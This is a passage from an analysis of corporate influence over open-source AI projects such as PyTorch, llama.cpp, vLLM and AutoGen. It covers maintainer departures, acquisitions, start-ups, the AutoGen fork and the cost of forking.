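| Who can overrule the reviewers? | Seats, vetoes and powers of appointment by employer |
| Who prevails in disputes? | How often contested proposals end the way each company wanted |

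Approvals are public on GitHub, so researchers could count them much as they count commits. The most useful figure would be how often a company's engineers get changes merged with approval only from their colleagues. If Microsoft can do this throughout the C# SDK but nowhere else in MCP, it controls only that SDK. If outsiders' changes always need the founding company's approval but its own changes never need theirs, the company controls the code even if outsiders write most of it.

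Formal powers matter when people disagree, so researchers need to count votes and vetoes as well as approvals. The results of disputes are the most direct evidence of influence. A company that often gets its way when most other companies object has control, whatever its share of the work. But an approval may be a formality, and a company may win an argument because its engineers are right, so researchers would also have to read the discussions.

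For MCP, the formal powers are fairly clear and researchers can get figures on work and approvals, but there are too few documented disputes to show who usually wins. The companies may agree, or engineers may not bother to propose changes they expect Anthropic's maintainers to reject. To find out, researchers would have to ask contributors what they had decided not to propose.

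## When maintainers change employer or a company withdraws

A company's share of a project's work and votes can change as soon as one engineer resigns. The effect depends on whether the engineer took another job, a company hired the whole team, the maintainers started a business, or a sponsor stopped paying. The table shows what usually happens when roles belong to individuals.

| Event | Access | Decision authority | Legal ownership | Paid labour |
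|---|---|---|---|---|
| A maintainer moves to another company | The maintainer keeps it | The maintainer keeps it | No change | The old employer stops paying, and the new one may not start |
| A company hires a project's maintainers | They keep it | They keep it, but now share an employer | No change without a separate deal | The new employer pays |
| Maintainers found a company | They keep it | They keep it, and gain a financial interest in their decisions | No change if a foundation owns the name | Investors pay, and later customers |
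| A sponsor stops paying | Maintainers keep it until someone removes it | Maintainers can lose it through inactivity | The sponsor keeps whatever it owned | It shrinks or ends |

A2A's reserved seats work differently, because a company that loses its representative there appoints another.

### Soumith Chintala leaves Meta

Soumith Chintala led PyTorch for almost eight years as a Meta employee. In November 2025 he announced that he was leaving Meta, and he later became chief technology officer of the AI start-up Thinking Machines Lab, according to Outlook Business's *Mira Murati’s Thinking Machines Lab Takes Talent Hit*.

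In *Leaving Meta and PyTorch*, Chintala (2025) wrote that he had started planning his exit with his manager a year earlier. He had handed over once before, when he stepped down in 2020 to work on robotics, but he came back in 2022 when three colleagues left. This time he named seven people who were ready to manage without him. Three of them were not among PyTorch's core maintainers the following spring, so he seems to have meant the leaders of Meta's own PyTorch team.

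Chintala kept his role in the project despite the title of his post. PyTorch's *Core Maintainer Meeting April 17th* (2026) still listed him as lead five months later. For part of that time, he had the final say over PyTorch while working for a start-up, and Meta employed a large team writing the code.

On 1 May 2026 the core maintainers unanimously chose Alban Desmaison as the new lead. Before voting, they discussed whether a lead should mainly represent the project in public or provide a coherent vision and settle conflicts. They also discussed a fixed term, but the published notes record no decision on it. According to the PyTorch Foundation (2026), Desmaison was a research engineer at Meta in August, so the role had returned to a Meta employee.

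Under the rules that accompanied PyTorch 2.1, 75% of the core maintainers could remove a lead. They would elect a successor by ranked-choice voting after a removal, or if a lead became permanently unavailable. The rules did not cover a lead who wanted to step down, but the core maintainers voted anyway. They all agreed, so the voting method made no difference. In MCP, by contrast, the remaining lead can choose a successor without a vote.

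The same PyTorch rules give the lead the final say on new core maintainers. In *New Core Maintainers Announcement*, Desmaison welcomed Natalia Gimelshein, Horace He and Joe Spisak after meetings in December and January. If the rule still applied, Chintala, who had already left Meta, had to approve all three.

Meta's share of PyTorch's core maintainers has probably fallen. When PyTorch announced Desmaison's promotion to the group, five of the seven members worked for Meta. By August 2026 PyTorch listed nine, still including Chintala. Spisak, a former Meta product director, now works for Reflection AI, according to SXSW London's *Joe Spisak*. Desmaison and Edward Yang were still at Meta. If Gregory Chanan and Nikita Shulga were too, Meta had at least four of the nine, and six if it also employed Gimelshein and He, whose employers are unconfirmed.

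Meta therefore lost at least Chintala's vote, under the same principle that gave Anthropic another member when it hired Den Delimarsky. Meta's employees could still protect a lead they liked. Removing a lead takes 75% of the nine votes, which rounds up to seven, so any three members can prevent it.

Chintala's departure had much less effect on who did the work. Meta's PyTorch team published plans for the first half of 2026 covering the compiler, training across many machines, documentation, mobile devices and performance. The team wrote that it planned for Meta's users and the wider community together, and that it had removed a few references to internal systems before publishing. A company can lose a project's leader and still set the agenda for much of the work, as long as it keeps paying the team.

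### Hugging Face hires the llama.cpp team

Georgi Gerganov created llama.cpp, a program for running language models on ordinary computers. Meta's original LLaMA model had required NVIDIA hardware, and llama.cpp made it usable on many more machines. On 20 February 2026, Gerganov and his team at GGML, which develops llama.cpp, joined Hugging Face.

Hugging Face's *GGML and llama.cpp join HF* (2026) said that "not much" would change for the project and that the team would continue to spend all its time maintaining llama.cpp. Two of the project's core contributors already worked for Hugging Face, so the company knew the code and the people well.

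Hugging Face's promise of staff time for llama.cpp is useful because a small team can now work on the project without finding its own income. But the company can reassign those employees later, and a public announcement does not bind it as a project's governance rules would. Hugging Face also did not need a vote from llama.cpp's other contributors to hire the people who lead the project.

Willison (2026), a developer, was optimistic because Hugging Face had managed its Transformers library well. That record is relevant, but Hugging Face's own employees wrote most of Transformers, and users may be happy with such a project even though outsiders have little control over it. The company's licence change for text-generation-inference is a less encouraging precedent.

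One of the partners' aims is "single-click" integration between llama.cpp and Transformers, which Hugging Face called a natural match. Most users would welcome this, but it would also favour models that developers publish in Hugging Face's format. A better test of the team's independence will therefore be how it treats an equally good feature that mainly helps a competing library or model-hosting site.

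### vLLM's creators start a company

In January 2026, several of vLLM's creators and core maintainers launched a company called Inferact. *Inferact Launched* (Mo, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes its mission as making vLLM "the world's AI inference engine" and making inference (running a trained model) cheaper and faster. Cooley (2026), the law firm that advised the company, reported that Inferact had raised $150 million at an $800 million valuation.

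Inferact, the startup formed by vLLM's creators, does not own vLLM. *Inference startup Inferact lands $150M to commercialize vLLM* (Temkin, 2026) reported that the creators had "transitioned the popular tool into a VC-backed startup", which makes it sound as if the project had become a company. But a month later the PyTorch Foundation (2026) still counted vLLM among its projects. Inferact can build products on the code, as anyone can, but employing the creators gave it no right to the project's name.

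Inferact's business gives its maintainers a reason to favour some changes over others. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the company appeared to be planning a paid version that customers could use without managing servers. A job advertisement mentioned tools for monitoring the software, finding faults and recovering from disasters. The founders also promised to keep improving the open-source version.

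None of the other companies that work on vLLM appears to have objected publicly, but they have reason to ask which features Inferact will reserve for its paid version. Suppose a Red Hat engineer offered vLLM a free disaster recovery feature like the one Inferact planned to sell. vLLM requires only one committer's approval, so a Red Hat colleague with merge rights could accept it. If other maintainers objected and the core maintainers could not agree, the lead maintainers would decide. The more of those leads Inferact employed, the more the outcome would depend on people whose employer stood to lose sales.

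Another concern is how reviewers divide their time. vLLM was merging about 64 changes a day by June 2026, so there is no sign that the new company slowed the project down. But this total doesn't show whether a rival's proposals wait longer than those from Inferact's staff. Researchers could check by identifying where each contributor worked and then comparing waiting times by employer.

Inferact also has strong reasons to treat other companies well. Its investors are betting on vLLM's popularity, which depends partly on continued support from chip makers and cloud companies. Those investors include Databricks Ventures and a University of California, Berkeley fund. Databricks and the university both helped maintain vLLM before Inferact existed, and they can now profit from Inferact's success, while other contributors may face a new competitor.

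Companies that dislike this arrangement may not escape it by switching projects. A start-up called RadixArk grew out of SGLang, a rival engine, in much the same way. Temkin's sources put its valuation at $400 million.

### How AutoGen split in two

AutoGen, a framework for building applications in which several AI agents work together, had no foundation to hold its assets when its creators fell out. Qingyun Wu of Penn State and Chi Wang of Microsoft Research developed it with colleagues at Microsoft and elsewhere and released it in 2023.

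Saplin reports in *Microsoft Autogen Has Split in 2... Wait 3... No, 4 Parts* that some of AutoGen's creators parted ways with Microsoft in September 2024 and forked the project on GitHub. In November they moved to a new organisation, AG2, with a fresh repository that did not link back to Microsoft's. They kept AutoGen's Discord server and the PyPI package names "autogen" and "pyautogen", under which they published their own updates.

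The split therefore divided the project's assets between the two groups.

| Asset | Who had it after the split |
|---|---|
| The existing code | Both, under its open licence |
| The original GitHub repository | Microsoft |
| The package name "pyautogen" | AG2 at first, then Microsoft |
| The package name "autogen" | AG2 |
| The original Discord server | AG2 |
| Microsoft's paid engineers | Microsoft |

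Microsoft could no longer publish its software as pyautogen because of what it called "a change to package ownership that was done without our involvement". Many of its maintainers also lost permission to read or post on the old Discord server, so Microsoft asked people to use GitHub or a new server. It stressed that its repository was the only official one.

Microsoft wrote in its *Clarification Regarding AutoGen Forks* that most of the original team was still working on AutoGen, and that more than 20 people at the company had spent some or all of their time on it over the previous year. Nobody at Microsoft was involved in any fork. The company thanked Wu and Wang for their contributions and called the trouble over packages and Discord "unfortunate confusion".

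AG2 describes itself as the continuation of AutoGen, led by its original creators. It contrasts its open, community-driven governance with Microsoft's "corporate-led" project. It also promises to keep programs written for the earlier AutoGen working, whereas Microsoft's version 0.4 was a rewrite that could break them.

Both AG2 and Microsoft can claim to continue the original project. AG2 kept two leading creators and the old programming interface, while Microsoft kept the repository and, by its own account, most of the team. AG2's claim to be more open is harder to assess. It describes its maintainers as volunteers from several organisations, but anyone who wants to join them must contact Wang and Wu. This differs from company control, but newcomers still depend on two people. Wang later moved to Google, according to IBM's *What is AutoGen?*.

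The package names mattered because many developers update software by name without checking who publishes it. Someone who updated pyautogen after the split could have received AG2's code without choosing to switch projects. This was arguably reasonable, since AG2 was continuing the version they already used, but it let whoever controlled the package account decide which project's code users received.

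Microsoft eventually regained control of the name pyautogen. According to Microsoft's *pyautogen*, the package now installs the latest version of the company's redesigned AutoGen, and anyone who needs the old 0.2 version has to request it specifically. However, AG2's package page describes both old names as aliases for AG2, which conflicts with Microsoft's description of pyautogen. A developer following an old tutorial could easily install the wrong project.

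### Microsoft stops developing AutoGen

Microsoft released the rewritten version of AutoGen in January 2025. On 2 October, less than a year after the split, it stopped adding features and put the project into maintenance mode, according to the software company Atlan. Developers who had just adapted their programs to the new design had to consider moving again, to the Microsoft Agent Framework.

VentureBeat reported that Microsoft at first promised AutoGen would "continue to receive bug fixes, security patches and stability updates". In *AutoGen*, Microsoft now describes the project as "community managed going forward". This commitment is weaker because it does not specify who will write the fixes. The repository is still in Microsoft's GitHub organisation, so volunteers who take over the work need Microsoft's permission to merge their changes.

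Microsoft seems to have moved its investment to a newer product instead of leaving the field. Microsoft (2026) calls the Agent Framework the successor to AutoGen and Semantic Kernel, another of its frameworks for building AI applications. The Agent Framework's first stable version came out in April 2026. Microsoft kept control of AutoGen's official repository while encouraging users to stop using AutoGen.

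There appear to be no published figures on how quickly AutoGen's maintainers released fixes or answered issues after this change. It is also hard to find a well-documented case of an AI project whose maintenance declined after its sponsor cut staff. Block's layoffs are the closest example, but the goose project survived them.

Part of a project can lose all its active maintainers. In June 2026, PyTorch listed only emeritus maintainers for TorchText and TorchAudio, its libraries for text and sound, so nobody on the list was still responsible for sorting issues or fixing bugs. PyTorch gave no reason, and people may have stopped maintaining the libraries because fewer developers needed them.

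PyTorch also has a category for "sunsetted" modules, which includes TorchServe and TorchTune. A clear label like this helps users more than a repository that still looks active, because they can plan a replacement before they need an urgent fix. AutoGen's warning does the same, but it recommends the company's own successor project and does not mention AG2.

### When a fork is a credible threat

The AG2 fork gave AutoGen's users another option, but there is no sign that it changed Microsoft's plans. Microsoft released its rewrite of AutoGen after the split and later retired the project.

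AG2 also began with advantages that most forks lack. Its leaders had helped create the software, and they already controlled packages and a chat server that users relied on. Microsoft's rewrite of AutoGen helped too. Leaving a project usually means extra work, but following Microsoft to version 0.4 was also difficult, so staying with the old design under AG2 could be easier.

Copying a project's code into a fork takes minutes, but keeping the fork up to date with the original can take years. A fork of vLLM would have access to all of the original's 64 changes a day, and most would probably merge automatically. If one in ten conflicted with the fork's own changes, its engineers would have to resolve about six conflicts a day. They could ignore the original's updates, but then they would have to write their own support for new models and chips.

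Anyone who forked llama.cpp to escape Hugging Face's influence would start without the team that knows the code best. A company unhappy with Inferact would have a similar problem unless, like Red Hat, it employed experienced vLLM committers.

Anyone who forked vLLM, including Inferact, would have to choose a new name, because the foundation holds the vLLM name. AutoGen had no neutral owner to decide who should publish under the old names. A foundation could have helped, but only if it had controlled the package accounts as well as the trademark.

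The cost of a fork also determines how much bad treatment companies will tolerate. Suppose maintaining one would cost $2 million a year. A company acting alone would rationally put up with any favouritism that cost it less than that. If five companies split this cost equally, each would pay $400,000 and have reason to leave over smaller problems. They would still have to agree on who should lead the new project, and they might argue about control again.

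A threat to fork works better against a sudden, obvious change than against a series of small advantages. When Hugging Face changed the licence of text-generation-inference, several companies had the same problem at the same time and responded with forks. But if Inferact's maintainers reviewed their colleagues' changes a few days sooner than everyone else's, each delay would be too small to justify a fork, and outsiders might never notice the pattern.
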